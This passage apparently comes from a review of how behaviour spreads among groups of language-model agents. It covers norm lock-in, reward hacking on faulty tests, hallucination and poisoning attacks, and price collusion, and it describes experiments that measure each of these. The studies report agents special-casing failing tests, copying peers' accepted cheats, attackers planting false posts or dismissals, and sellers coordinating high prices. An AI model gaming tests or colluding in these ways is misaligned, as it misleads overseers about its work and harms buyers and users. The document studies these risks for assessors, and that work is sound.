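- With probability (k − 1)/k, one of the others speaks and says B. If the meeting agrees, which has probability β, the agent forgets A.
- With probability 1/(2k), the agent itself speaks and says B, and again forgets A with probability β.
- With probability 1/(2k), it says A, and all k − 1 listeners add A to their lists.

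On average, the number of agents that know A grows if β is below (k − 1)/(2k − 1). This limit is 0.33 for meetings of two agents, 0.40 for three and 0.44 for five, and it approaches 0.5 for very large meetings. Below the limit, a single stray use of A can spread without any committed agents.

In the paper's simulations on contact records from a French high school, one committed person among 327 overturned the norm in 95% of runs when β was 0.336, but had no such effect when β was 1. The lower value is slightly above the limit for pairs but below the limit for groups of three, and the school's meetings had two to five members. The old norm had therefore probably already lost its stability, and the committed person only had to sway the outcome.

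Iacopini and colleagues also simulated 1,000 agents in meetings of a fixed size. Under the unanimity rule, the range of β in which a small minority took over shrank as meetings grew from two to five members, then widened again for much larger meetings. The members of a large meeting are less likely to all know the minority's name, but each agreement converts more agents. An assessor who compares only meetings of two and five could wrongly conclude that larger meetings always favour the established norm.

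No experiment with AI agents appears to have tested these predictions. Flint Ashery and colleagues list meetings of more than two agents as future work, and the later studies by Flint and colleagues and Passaro and colleagues used only pairs. *A unified framework for identifying influential nodes in hypergraphs* (2025) uses the group version with committed minorities, but its agents follow fixed rules. The nearest AI experiment is the shared-pool game in *Behavior is Not Enough*. Meeting size changed how closely agents' behaviour matched what they expected others to do, while population size had little effect on this match. However, this was not a naming game, and larger meetings also meant more contacts.

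Language models may not follow the theory's rules either. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) describes two ways they depart from the classical pairwise game. A listener may fail to agree on a name it already knows, which resembles a β below 1. It may also replace its whole list with a name it has never heard before. The model of Iacopini and colleagues allows this replacement only under the union rule in meetings of three or more, where another listener may already know the name. An assessor would have to measure how often each departure happens before using that model's thresholds.

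### Checks that separate the causes

Memory, population size and group reinforcement can each make a norm look permanent, and more than one may contribute. The following checks vary one factor at a time.

1. **Start from each norm.** Give all agents a history in which everyone followed norm A, and let them interact without any committed agents. Repeat this with norm B. If both norms persist, the population's history decides the outcome. If it always ends up with A, the agents have an individual or collective bias towards A. Llama populations, for example, abandoned agreement on "her" and "short" by themselves.

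2. **Clear the memories.** Take a settled population and delete the agents' records of past meetings, including shared notes and files. Compare how often it returns to the old norm with how often new agents choose that norm. If the two rates are the same, memory carried the norm. Then repeat the takeover test with memories of different lengths. In the majority-rule example, shortening the memory from five partners to three lowers the critical mass from 16.5% to 11.1%. The assessor should also ask single agents whether they would keep the norm if no peer followed it.

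3. **Change only the population size.** Keep pair meetings, memory length and the number of meetings per agent fixed, and compare 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. If repeated runs become more alike and the critical mass levels off as a percentage, the small populations differed because of chance. This is no reason to add a group term to the model.

4. **Reshuffle the partners.** Keep each agent's number of partners but draw new ones before every meeting, as Passaro and colleagues did. If the norm becomes easier or harder to overturn, repeated contact with the same neighbours affects its stability. This check is particularly important for agents that work in fixed teams.

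5. **Change only the meeting format.** Replace each meeting of three with three pair meetings among the same agents. The number of remembered choices must also stay the same, so an agent that remembers two meetings of three should remember four pair meetings. If the critical mass still differs, the meeting format affects lock-in. Near the critical mass, telling a takeover rate of 50% from one of 30% takes about 90 runs per format, with the same power and false-alarm rate as before.

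## Judging whether errors and cheating will cascade

Errors and cheating can spread through a population and do damage long before anything locks in. To find out whether a pairwise model can predict the spread, an assessor can show agents no examples of the behaviour, then one, then several. A pairwise model captures most of the spread if one example is enough for most agents to copy the behaviour, but it misses much of the spread if agents need several, as they often did before sharing the political posts described earlier.

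Let f(m) be the probability that an agent cheats after seeing cheats from m peers. If each example works independently of the others, then

f(m) = 1 − [1 − f(0)] × ([1 − f(1)] / [1 − f(0)])^m

The assessor measures f(0) and f(1), uses the pairwise model to predict f(2) and f(3) from them, and compares the predictions with measured values. If the measured values are higher, the pairwise model understates the spread. If they are lower, it overstates it.

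### Cheating on a faulty test

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how cheating passes between coding agents. The 17 preregistered experiments used 20,111 agents from six frontier models, but 16,129 of them ran gpt-5.6-luna. The total counts an agent once for each round it worked.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions were not to change the tests or write special code for test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task could not be completed. An agent could cheat by, for example, making its program return the wrong answer for that test's input.

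Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. Correct programs always failed them, so honest work was always labelled "rejected".

When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of agents whose record held only honest work. This comparison may overstate the influence of the cheat, because teammates worked on the same problem and all agents may be more likely to cheat on some problems than on others.

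A later experiment avoided this weakness by setting the number of accepted cheats in the record. The last column of the table shows the results of the formula above.

| Model | No cheat | One cheat | Three cheats | Three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% | over 99.9% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% | 99.7% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% | 89% |

Most of the increase in cheating came from the first example, and no model cheated more after three examples than independent influences would predict. For gpt-5.6-terra, the pairwise prediction was 21 percentage points too high. This looks like simple contagion, in which later examples partly repeat the information in the first. Testing these agents with one example at a time would not underestimate the risk from three.

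In another experiment, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat that a real agent had written, but only 11 of 84 copied one that the experimenters had written. An assessor who tests agents with an invented example may therefore wrongly conclude that they resist a cheat that would spread in practice.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. All the OpenAI models in the study and two small open models cheated more after seeing a cheat.

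The ranking of models by how often they cheat can change with the type of cheat. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models to cheat, then gave other models 3, 5 or 10 pieces of code from one of these cheaters as references. When the cheat altered how the test software reported results, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 52% of its submissions with 3 references, 74% with 5 and 85% with 10, while GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%.

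The results for Qwen3-235B fit simple contagion less well. It cheated in 9%, 25% and 41% of submissions as the number of references increased. If each reference had acted independently, the 9% rate would imply rates of 15% and 28% for the other two, so the references may have reinforced one another. But they all came from one teammate, and the experiment did not test the effect of only one reference. It therefore does not show whether this model responds to several sources or just to repetition.

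### Approval and warnings

In Vaid's experiments, a record that everyone could read and a signal of what the system approved both affected the whole team at once. The signal led agents to cheat even when they had no earlier cheat to copy. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents cheated in teams with an empty record.

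It's possible to check roughly whether approval changes the influence of a teammate's cheat or only adds to it, using counts from three of Vaid's experiments:

- Neither approval nor a cheat in view: 4 of 68 agents cheated (6%).
- The approval sentence alone: 30 of 68 (44%).
- A teammate's cheat alone, with no labels or approval sentence: 54 of 84 (64%).
- An accepted cheat together with the approval sentence: 81 of 84 (96%).

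If approval and the teammate's cheat acted independently, the last figure would be about 79%. Adding their effects in log-odds gives 96%, the figure Vaid observed. A model that adds one log-odds term for approval and one for the cheat therefore describes these results well, though comparing separate experiments is only a rough check.

Rejecting a cheat often failed to stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. In another, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

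Before the system had accepted a cheat, warnings from honest agents worked well. With one unlabelled cheat among six teammates' submissions, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody warned them, 12 after one warning in the team chat, and 2 after two. Each warning cut cheating by about the same proportion, so there is no sign that they reinforced each other. But when an honest agent left a note in the record, above its own code, instead of in the chat, it had almost no effect.

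A peer's warning had less effect on cheating when the record had accepted another peer's cheat. Across the experiments, a warning cut the odds of cheating by a factor of about 25, but by a factor of only about 7 when the cheat had been accepted. In a direct comparison, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat was accepted, and 20% if it was unlabelled. A model that gives each message a fixed effect would miss this difference. Measuring the warning's effect separately for accepted and unlabelled cheats would capture it, and does not require a hypergraph.

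Team size also matters when agents share a record. If each agent has a 6% chance of cheating unprompted, the chance that at least one cheats in the first round is 22% in a team of 4 and 63% in a team of 16. That cheat then reaches everyone through the shared record, so the larger team is at greater risk even though no agent responds to a combination of peers. With an empty record, 0 of 155 agents cheated in teams of 7 and 2 of 159 in teams of 256, so being in a large team did not by itself make an agent more likely to cheat.

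Cheating also carried over to new problems within a conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on a first problem, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen an accepted cheat. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a fresh session between tasks may therefore prevent much of the carry-over.

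### Networks of 256 agents

To test how far cheating spreads without a common record, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest code. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from the honest agents kept that share at 12%.

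Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This gap is consistent with simple contagion between neighbours, but it probably overstates their influence. All 3,055 agents working on a second problem followed the rule, and if the 2% includes them, some of the gap comes from the difference between the problems.

The planted cheater also cannot explain most of the early cheating. The 11% who cheated were about 84 of the 764 agents in four networks, but at most 24 agents had the planted cheater as a neighbour. Another of Vaid's experiments suggests that agents may have learned from their teammates' failures that honest work would not pass. In that experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated after seeing an empty record. The experiment compared only zero and six failures, so it doesn't show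 whether agents need to see several. An assessor should test the effect of seeing failures separately, because giving up on honest work could follow a different response function from copying a cheat.

### Clustered and random networks

Cheating reached 26% of agents in Vaid's clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours were linked to one another, and 34% in the random networks.

Vaid notes that the design had little power to detect such a difference. The published counts suggest that the comparison included only two networks of each kind. Treating their agents as independent would give a p-value of about 0.02, but agents in the same network influence one another, so the sample size should be the number of networks.

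Researchers have long used this comparison to tell simple from complex contagion. Clustering gives an agent several neighbours who may adopt a behaviour together, while random links carry the behaviour to more new agents. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2024) describes this as a trade-off between reinforcement and reach. In its model, each exposure leads to adoption with probability p1 until an agent has met a threshold number of adopters, and with probability p2 after that.

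Suppose that the threshold is three, every agent has six neighbours, and three neighbouring agents start a behaviour. In a random network, they reach 14 others, each exposed once. In a ring where everyone has links to the three nearest agents on either side, they reach only six others. Two of these see three adopters, two see two and two see one. With p2 = 0.9, the expected numbers of new adopters in the first step are:

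| p1 | Clustered | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 4.2 |

The clustered network gains more adopters than the random one only when a single exposure rarely persuades an agent to adopt. In Vaid's unlabelled records, one cheater among six teammates led 76% of agents to cheat. At that rate, the random network would gain about 11 adopters in the first step and the clustered one at most six.

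In full simulations, Wan and colleagues found that clustering helps mainly when p1 is close to 0 and p2 is close to 1. Even under the most favourable conditions, the clustered network had an advantage of at least 5% in only 22% of the combinations of p1 and p2. Its advantage shrank further when agents had more neighbours, stayed influential for longer or had a higher threshold.

This explains why Vaid's result need not conflict with *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, which found that beliefs spread further in clustered networks. Adoption in that study was near zero without reinforcement and near certain with it.

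In a simulated version of a classic human experiment, adoption was also lower on average in clustered networks. In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents re-enact 30 social experiments, including one in which a behaviour had spread further among people in clustered networks. Their version had 16 agents with four contacts each and two initial adopters. In 40 runs with eight models, adoption was higher in the clustered network 10 times, higher in the random network 16 times and equal 14 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

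One run shows how the reversal can happen. In the random network, all 14 other agents encountered the behaviour. Only eight did in the clustered network, because the four agents linking the first adopters' neighbourhood to the rest did not adopt it. In each network, half of the agents that encountered the behaviour adopted it, so the clustered network had fewer adopters only because fewer agents encountered it.

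The comparison is therefore a one-sided test. If a behaviour spreads clearly further in clustered networks than in random ones, agents probably need reinforcement to adopt it. If it spreads equally far or further in random networks, they may or may not need reinforcement, because Wan and colleagues found this result for many reinforced behaviours. Measuring f(1), f(2) and f(3) directly takes less effort and is more informative.

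### False claims in teams of three to twelve

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) measured how false claims spread when agents answer factual questions and read one another's answers over five rounds. In teams under attack, for example from an agent that planted false claims, the hallucination rate (the share of an agent's claims that are false and unsupported) rose with team size. It was 0.094 with 3 agents, 0.118 with 6, 0.139 with 9 and 0.157 with 12.

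Adding agents can also change how many peers each one reads, so the number of agents may not be the cause. If every agent reads every other, each has 2 peers in a team of 3 and 11 in a team of 12. Jamshidi does not state how the connections between agents or the number of compromised agents changed with team size. Varying team size while holding the number of peers per agent and the share of compromised agents fixed would separate these causes.

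How the agents were connected also had a large effect. With six agents under attack, the rate was 0.091 in a ring, 0.126 when everyone was connected and 0.139 in a network with hubs. The difference between the ring and the hub network is about three quarters as large as the difference between 3 and 12 agents. However, each agent had fewer peers in the ring than in the fully connected team, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the pattern of links from the effect of their number.

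None of these results shows joint influence. Jamshidi's model calculates, for each pair of agents, the probability that one adopts a claim from the other, based on the source's confidence, the disagreement between the two and the network's structure. The published procedure uses this probability to decide whether an agent will see a peer's answer. The model has no term for two peers who make the same false claim, so an assessor would have to test directly how an agent responds to one such peer and to two.

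The study also does not show that teams are worse than single agents. The rate was 0.131 for a single agent and 0.118 for a team of six. In a separate test of six-agent teams, the rate rose from 0.082 after one round to 0.161 after ten. Agents have not read one another's answers in the first round, so something other than interaction must explain the low starting rate, perhaps the mix of models. The rise over the rounds is better evidence that interaction spreads errors.

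Some details in the paper cast doubt on its exact figures. It reports 31,608 agent outputs for 1,317 questions, or 24 per question, but a single run with six agents and five rounds would produce 30, and the paper describes 100 runs per configuration. It also gives two hallucination rates, 0.018 and 0.006, for teams that were not under attack.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) supports the view that wiring affects how errors spread. It fits a mean-field infection model to errors in teams of language-model agents and reproduces both the rapid spread in hub-based or densely connected teams and the slower spread in decentralised ones. Its preferred rule has a product form, which in epidemic models usually means multiplying an agent's separate chances of escaping each neighbour's influence. If that is the case here, pairwise influence was enough to reproduce the average curves. Even with a good fit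 to the averages, several agents may have jointly influenced another in particular meetings.

### Poisoned posts in a trading system

Extra agents can also dampen an error. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a simulated trading system in which three analyst agents read social media, company accounts and news. A coordinator combined their reports into a forecast, which led to a trade after a risk check. An attacker added negative posts about Apple to the social media feed. The researchers compared this design with a single agent that read everything, and with designs that had two or three coordinators and a final agent to merge their views.

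The table shows the effect when 75% of the posts the system read came from the attacker. Forecast shifts are in the system's own units, and changes in return are in percentage points over one month.

| Design | Shift in final forecast | Change in return |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −1.39 | −5.4 |
| Three analysts, one coordinator | −0.59 | −4.4 |
| Three analysts, two coordinators | −0.48 | −1.4 |
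| Three analysts, one optimistic and one pessimistic coordinator | −0.59 | −1.3 |
| Three analysts, three coordinators | −0.40 | −0.8 |

The designs differ in number of agents, wiring and instructions, so the study cannot show that the number of agents caused the damping. A simpler explanation is that only one of the three analysts read the poisoned posts. In the design with one coordinator, that analyst's forecast shifted by −1.41. If the other two did not change, a plain average would shift by −0.47, not far from the coordinator's actual −0.59. The same calculation gives −0.43 for both the design with two similar coordinators and the design with three, where the actual shifts were −0.48 and −0.40. An average adds up the analysts' separate influences, so a pairwise model accounts for most of the damping.

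The design with three coordinators shows little sign of joint influence, since the average of their shifts predicts the merged shift to within 0.07 at every level of poisoning. Joint influence should have been easiest to find there, because the merging agent was told to give less weight to outliers and more to views on which coordinators agreed. The result with the optimistic and pessimistic coordinators is more puzzling, because their forecasts shifted by only −0.21 and −0.08 while the merged forecast shifted by −0.59, more than the two combined. The merging agent may have reacted to the combination or magnified small changes. Giving it one altered report at a time, then both, would distinguish these explanations.

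Sua and colleagues repeated the tests with a second model. The single agent's forecast again shifted the most, but with 75% of posts poisoned, its return fell by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for the design with one coordinator. The designs with two or three coordinators again lost the least. All the experiments cover one stock in one month, with five runs per condition. Sua and colleagues note that a negative story can sometimes match a company's real prospects, particularly in a falling market. In that case, the system that best resists the story might lose the most money.

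To separate the causes, an assessor could vary one at a time. Keeping three analysts and letting one, two or all three read the poisoned feed would test the effect of shared input. Adding coordinators without changing what anyone reads would test the effect of the number of agents, and rerouting reports among the same agents would test the effect of who reports to whom.

### Forecasting an attack from ordinary logs

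An operator may want to know how a population would respond to an attack without staging one. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* tests whether logs of normal operation are enough to predict this. Twelve agents running Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly met in random pairs and chose whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts. Their instructions rewarded matching choices, and each agent remembered its last five meetings. After 15 normal rounds, the researchers replaced k agents with attackers that always chose to dismiss.

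The forecast has three steps.

1. From the normal rounds, calculate g(d), the average probability that an agent dismisses the alert when d of its five remembered partners did.
2. If honest agents dismiss with probability m and there are N agents in total, a random partner dismisses with probability φ = [k + (N − k − 1)m]/(N − 1).
3. Treat the five memories as independent draws and find the m that reproduces itself:

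m = Σ C(5,d) φ^d (1 − φ)^(5−d) g(d), with d running from 0 to 5

Here C(5,d) is the number of ways to choose d of the five memories. With a slightly rougher formula for φ, the researchers predicted dismissal rates of 59.9%, 65.4% and 68.0% for two, four and five attackers. The observed rates were 60.6%, 65.8% and 68.5%. They chose the type of model after seeing attacks with one, three and six attackers, but they used only normal rounds to calculate g(d).

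Whether pairs are enough depends partly on the shape of g(d). If g(d) = a + bd, the sum in step 3 reduces to a + 5bφ, so each remembered partner adds the same amount and combinations of partners do not matter. This straight line had an average error of 1.0 percentage point across ten settings of population size and number of attackers, compared with 2.3 for the measured curve. At the three doses above, the measured curve had the smaller error, 0.6 points compared with 1.7. Treating each partner's influence as separate therefore describes these populations well.

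The number of agents made little difference when the share of attackers was fixed. With half the population attacking, honest agents dismissed 68.8% of the time in populations of 12, 68.1% in 24 and 67.4% in 48. Any agent could meet any other, and the study did not test other arrangements.

The fitted curve was also too shallow for a second stable state, although its slope is too uncertain to rule one out completely. In the recovery tests, six attackers were active for 5 or 30 rounds before honest agents replaced them. Dismissals returned to about 53% in both cases, close to the normal level, which is consistent with a single stable state.

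An accurate estimate of the average can still miss dangerous episodes. With six attackers among 12 agents, honest agents dismissed the alert 69% of the time on average. But within 60 rounds, all eight runs had at least three consecutive rounds in which 75% or more of the honest agents dismissed it. One of eight runs without attackers also had such an episode. To anticipate these episodes, an operator has to simulate individual runs as well.

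The method also depends on what the logs contain. Tests of a single agent with invented histories overestimated normal dismissals by 18 percentage points, so a log from a real population was better. But agents in normal operation may never see enough bad examples. In a simulated population with a real tipping point, logs that missed the steep part of the response curve produced a flat forecast. Logs from agents that almost never cheat would have the same gap, because they would contain no record of what happens after two or three cheats.

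Counting choices also leaves out the arguments behind them. In one test, an explicit rule forbade dismissal, and agents almost always obeyed it. The forecast dismissal rate with six attackers was about 1%, but the actual rate was 4.9% when the attackers gave persuasive reasons. The 3.9-point error was within the researchers' tolerance of 5 points, yet there were about five times as many violations as predicted. For rare errors and cheats, an assessor should judge a forecast by the ratio of actual to predicted violations, and should plant a few realistic examples, with their arguments, in a test copy of the system.

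## Judging whether agents will collude

A price agreement holds only while every seller keeps to it, so whether one seller profits from a high price depends on what all the others do together. An error, by contrast, can spread through a team one agent at a time.

The standard pricing experiment cannot show this because it has only two sellers. As *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes it, two GPT-4 agents repeatedly set prices, and the researchers compare their prices over the last 50 periods with the competitive price and the monopoly price. At the competitive price, neither seller could earn more in a single period by changing only its own price. The monopoly price gives the sellers the highest total profit.

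### Profits that add up pair by pair

In a polymatrix game, each player plays a two-player game with every other player, and its payoff is the sum:

payoff of i = Σ_j a_ij(s_i, s_j)

Here s_i is the action that player i chooses and a_ij is its payoff from the game with j. *Social Network Games* (2012) notes that one player's action therefore always has the same influence on another's payoff, whatever the other players do. *Some coordination problems are harder than others* (2023) points out that a player must also use the same action with all its neighbours.

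Suppose sellers A, B and C each have a cost of 10 and can charge 15 or 14. In a shared market, one buyer per round buys from the cheapest seller, and sellers that tie for cheapest split the profit. A polymatrix version divides the same demand into three equal markets, one for each pair of sellers, and each seller charges the same price in both of its markets. The table shows A's profit when it charges 15.

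| Rivals charging 14 | One shared market | Three pair markets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Only B | 0 | 0.83 |
| Only C | 0 | 0.83 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

In the pair markets, each rival's price cut costs A 0.83, whether or not the other rival also cuts. In the shared market, one cut costs A everything, so a second makes no difference. The joint term used earlier for switching probabilities (both, minus only B, minus only C, plus neither) is 0 for the pair markets and 1.67 for the shared one.

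Some markets with many sellers are still polymatrix games, meaning that each seller's profit is a sum of terms that each involve only one rival. This is the case if a seller's sales fall by a fixed amount for every unit it adds to its own price, and rise by a fixed amount for every unit that any rival adds. *Separable games* (2020) gives the public good game as an example of a game that cannot be split into pairs. An assessor therefore has to look at how prices determine sales, because the number of sellers doesn't show whether a market can be split this way.

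A payoff that depends on several rivals' prices together does not by itself show that a seller reacts to those rivals in combination. If sellers abandon a high price as soon as any one rival undercuts them, a price war can spread as a simple contagion, in which one exposure is enough. Establishing the high price is harder, because A earns something by charging 15 only if B and C both charge 15. A cautious seller in A's position might therefore wait until both have done so.

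### How much sellers must value the future

A seller gains immediately by undercutting the others, so an agreement lasts only if sellers expect undercutting to bring later losses. Suppose n identical sellers share a monopoly profit of M per period. If any of them undercuts, they all charge only their cost from then on and earn no profit. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a seller values a unit of profit next period relative to a unit now.

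1. A seller that keeps to the agreement earns M/n in every period. The total value is M/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = M/[n(1 − δ)].
2. A seller that undercuts very slightly earns almost all of M once and nothing afterwards.
3. Keeping to the agreement is at least as good if M/[n(1 − δ)] ≥ M, which simplifies to δ ≥ (n − 1)/n.

If M is 100, two sellers earn 50 each per period. At a discount factor of 0.5, that income is worth 50/(1 − 0.5) = 100, the same as undercutting would bring. Five sellers earn only 20 each, so the discount factor must reach 0.8 before their income is worth 20/(1 − 0.8) = 100. Adding sellers makes collusion harder to sustain because each seller gains more by undercutting and loses less in the price war that follows.

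This increase occurs only because the sellers share one market. In the polymatrix version, undercutting doubles a seller's profit for one period however many rivals it has, so the required discount factor is 0.5 for any number of sellers.

The condition shows when an agreement could last, but not whether agents will find one. It also assumes that nobody knows when the last period will be. If sellers knew, a rational seller would undercut in the last period because it would have no future profit to protect. Its rivals would expect this and undercut one period earlier, and so on back to the start.

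### From two sellers to five

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested markets of two to five sellers, all running the open model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Each agent saw its own prices, sales and profits, and its rivals' prices, for up to 100 past rounds, but not the demand formula. They prompted each agent to maximise long-run profit with a discount factor of 0.95.

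The researchers ran each market size ten times, for up to 1,000 periods per run. They ended a run early if all prices stayed within 5% of the lowest one for 100 consecutive periods, which they called convergence. A seller's cost is 1. The table's competitive and monopoly prices come from applying the experiment's demand formula to each number of sellers. The last column shows where the observed price lies between the competitive price (0%) and the monopoly price (100%).

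| Sellers | Average rounds to convergence | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Position between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195.1 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 73% |
| 3 | 208.3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 542.1 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 42% |
| 5 | None in 1,000 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 26% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion takes longer and becomes less stable as sellers are added, and that it fails with five. Collusion clearly declines beyond three sellers, but three colluded more successfully than two and reached the full monopoly price.

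The five sellers never settled on one price, but buyers still paid more because competition was weak. Keppo and colleagues compared every market with the two-seller competitive price of 1.47, which puts the five-seller price only 3% above the competitive level. But competition among five sellers should produce a price of about 1.31, and the observed price was 15% above that. Some sellers may have charged even more, because the observed price was the average of the lowest prices in the final period.

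The convergence test also becomes harder to pass as sellers are added. If each seller independently strays from the common price in 1% of periods, the average wait for 100 consecutive periods in which nobody strays is about 325 periods with two sellers and 3,100 with five. Passing the test does not show that sellers are colluding, since pairs of agents told to care only about immediate profit converged on the competitive price after 159 rounds.

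Impatience does not explain the five-seller result. The agents' discount factor was 0.95, well above the 0.8 that five sellers need in the simple model. In the experiment's own market, where a small price cut does not attract every buyer, the minimum discount factor for sustaining the monopoly price is about 0.39 for two sellers and 0.62 for five. An agreement among five could therefore have lasted, but the agents did not settle on one. In their written reasons, they often mentioned a fear of undercutting and price wars, which is consistent with a failure to settle on an agreement, though those reasons may not reflect how a model chose its price.

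Anthropic observed collusion among as many as eight agents in its pricing game, so five sellers is not a general limit. The effect of adding agents also depends on the task. Larger populations made the outcome more certain in naming games played in pairs, but made agreement harder here. Because every seller saw every other seller's prices, adding sellers increased both the size of the population and the number of agents each seller faced, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

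### When sellers differ

The same study tested how differences between two sellers affect their prices. Agents in the table were patient (discount factor 0.95) unless otherwise noted. Q-learning is a simpler method in which a program learns the value of each price by trial and error.

| Pair of sellers | Average rounds to convergence | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical agents | 195.1 | 22% |
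| One patient, one interested only in immediate profit | 140.8 | 10% |
| One unable to see its rival's past prices | 151.2 | 7% |
| A 32-billion-parameter and a 14-billion-parameter model | 458.4 | 21% |
| Language model and Q-learning program that had stopped learning | None in 1,000 | 2% |
| Language model and Q-learning program still learning | None in 1,000 | 8% |

Differences in patience, information and type of algorithm all weakened collusion, but a difference in model size only delayed it. The larger model tended to hold a steady price that the smaller one eventually followed.

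The result for hidden prices fits the theory. If a rival notices a price cut with probability ρ, two identical sellers need a discount factor of at least 1/(1 + ρ) to collude, up from 0.5 when the rival notices every cut. When the rival notices only a quarter of cuts, they need 0.8, the same as five sellers who notice every cut.

These tests used only two sellers, so they do not show how one unusual seller would affect a larger cartel. In theory, collusion requires every member to be patient enough. If each seller independently has an 80% chance of being patient enough, the chance that all of them are is 64% with two sellers and 33% with five.

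The researchers repeated some of the two-seller tests with GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition. Patient pairs charged 2.31, or 57% above the competitive price. Prices were lower when the agents differed, at 36% above the competitive price when only one agent was patient and 42% above it when only one could see its rival's prices. Telling patient pairs to avoid collusion brought the price down to 1.04, close to cost.

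However, GPT-5-mini's high prices were not a good strategy. At 2.31, each seller earns about 0.24 per period, compared with 0.34 at the monopoly price and 0.22 under competition. Pairs interested only in immediate profit charged 1.05, which was far too low for that goal. An assessor should compare profits as well as prices before concluding that agents have learned to collude effectively.

### Three sellers that can talk

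*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines 15 kinds of failure in groups of agents. Collusion-like coordination and conformity arose "with non-trivial frequency", according to the abstract listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, where the study is titled *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*.

In the pricing experiment, three sellers, each with a cost of 10, set prices for ten rounds. In every round, the cheapest seller won the sale and each seller sent a message to the others. A run counted as collusive if prices trended upwards or the winning price stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with a basic prompt, none of five with advice to value long-term returns, and three of five when the prompt also gave the agents a patient personality. The difference between none and three could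 easily be chance (p = 0.17).

Some of these runs involved open agreement. In one published example, the sellers all charged 15 from the first round and wrote about working together and avoiding price wars. They still charged 15 in the tenth round, when a seller who cut its price to 14 would have earned 4 instead of 1.67. Either they did not know that the game was ending, or they were following the agreement without working out what it was worth.

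The evidence for conformity is mixed. In one experiment, seven agents relied on popular news sources and three on expert sources, and a summarising agent judged whether a false story was true. It gave the wrong verdict in six of ten runs, which Huang and colleagues attribute to pressure from the majority. But by their own counts, most of the agents' true-or-false judgments were wrong in only two of those runs. In the other four, the summarising agent went against the majority.

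A second experiment gives better evidence. A moderator chose between two repairs for a faulty phone after hearing from seven agents on one side and three on the other. In eight runs the moderator initially favoured the smaller side's repair, and in seven of those it ended up choosing the larger side's. But the larger side would also tend to win if each speaker separately added a fixed amount to the moderator's log-odds.

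These experiments show that such behaviour can occur in a group, but they cannot separate group effects from pair effects. Every experiment had three sellers, everyone received every message, and the same agents never dealt with each other in pairs for comparison.

One of its other experiments shows how a two-agent test can miss a group problem. Three agents, A, B and C, shared a processor with 20 cheap hours, and each needed 10 hours for its job. An agent that finished a stage of its job could move another agent to the front of the queue. When moving another agent was free, A and C tended to help each other and use up the cheap hours, leaving B unable to finish. With only two agents, 20 hours would be enough for both, so they would have no one to shut out. An $80 fee for each move made the alliance temporary.

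### Who belongs to the coalition

A coalition's success depends on more than the number of agents. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) argues that agents in a coalition have to consider who belongs to it and whether members will stay, and that two-player games do not test this.

An alliance can fail because a single agent refuses to join. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in four-player games an unfair advantage that they could use only if a partner of their choice also accepted it. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer, but for one of the two advantages tested, it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's invitations led to an alliance. Gemini 2.5 Flash was just as willing but usually chose GPT-4.1, and 97% of its invitations succeeded. Testing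 each agent's willingness would not have revealed this difference.

An operator should not rely on one such member for protection. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same advantage neutrally, Claude accepted it in 49% of cases. Agents willing to collude may also find another partner. In a shared market, by contrast, sellers cannot simply leave out one that refuses, because it can undercut them all.

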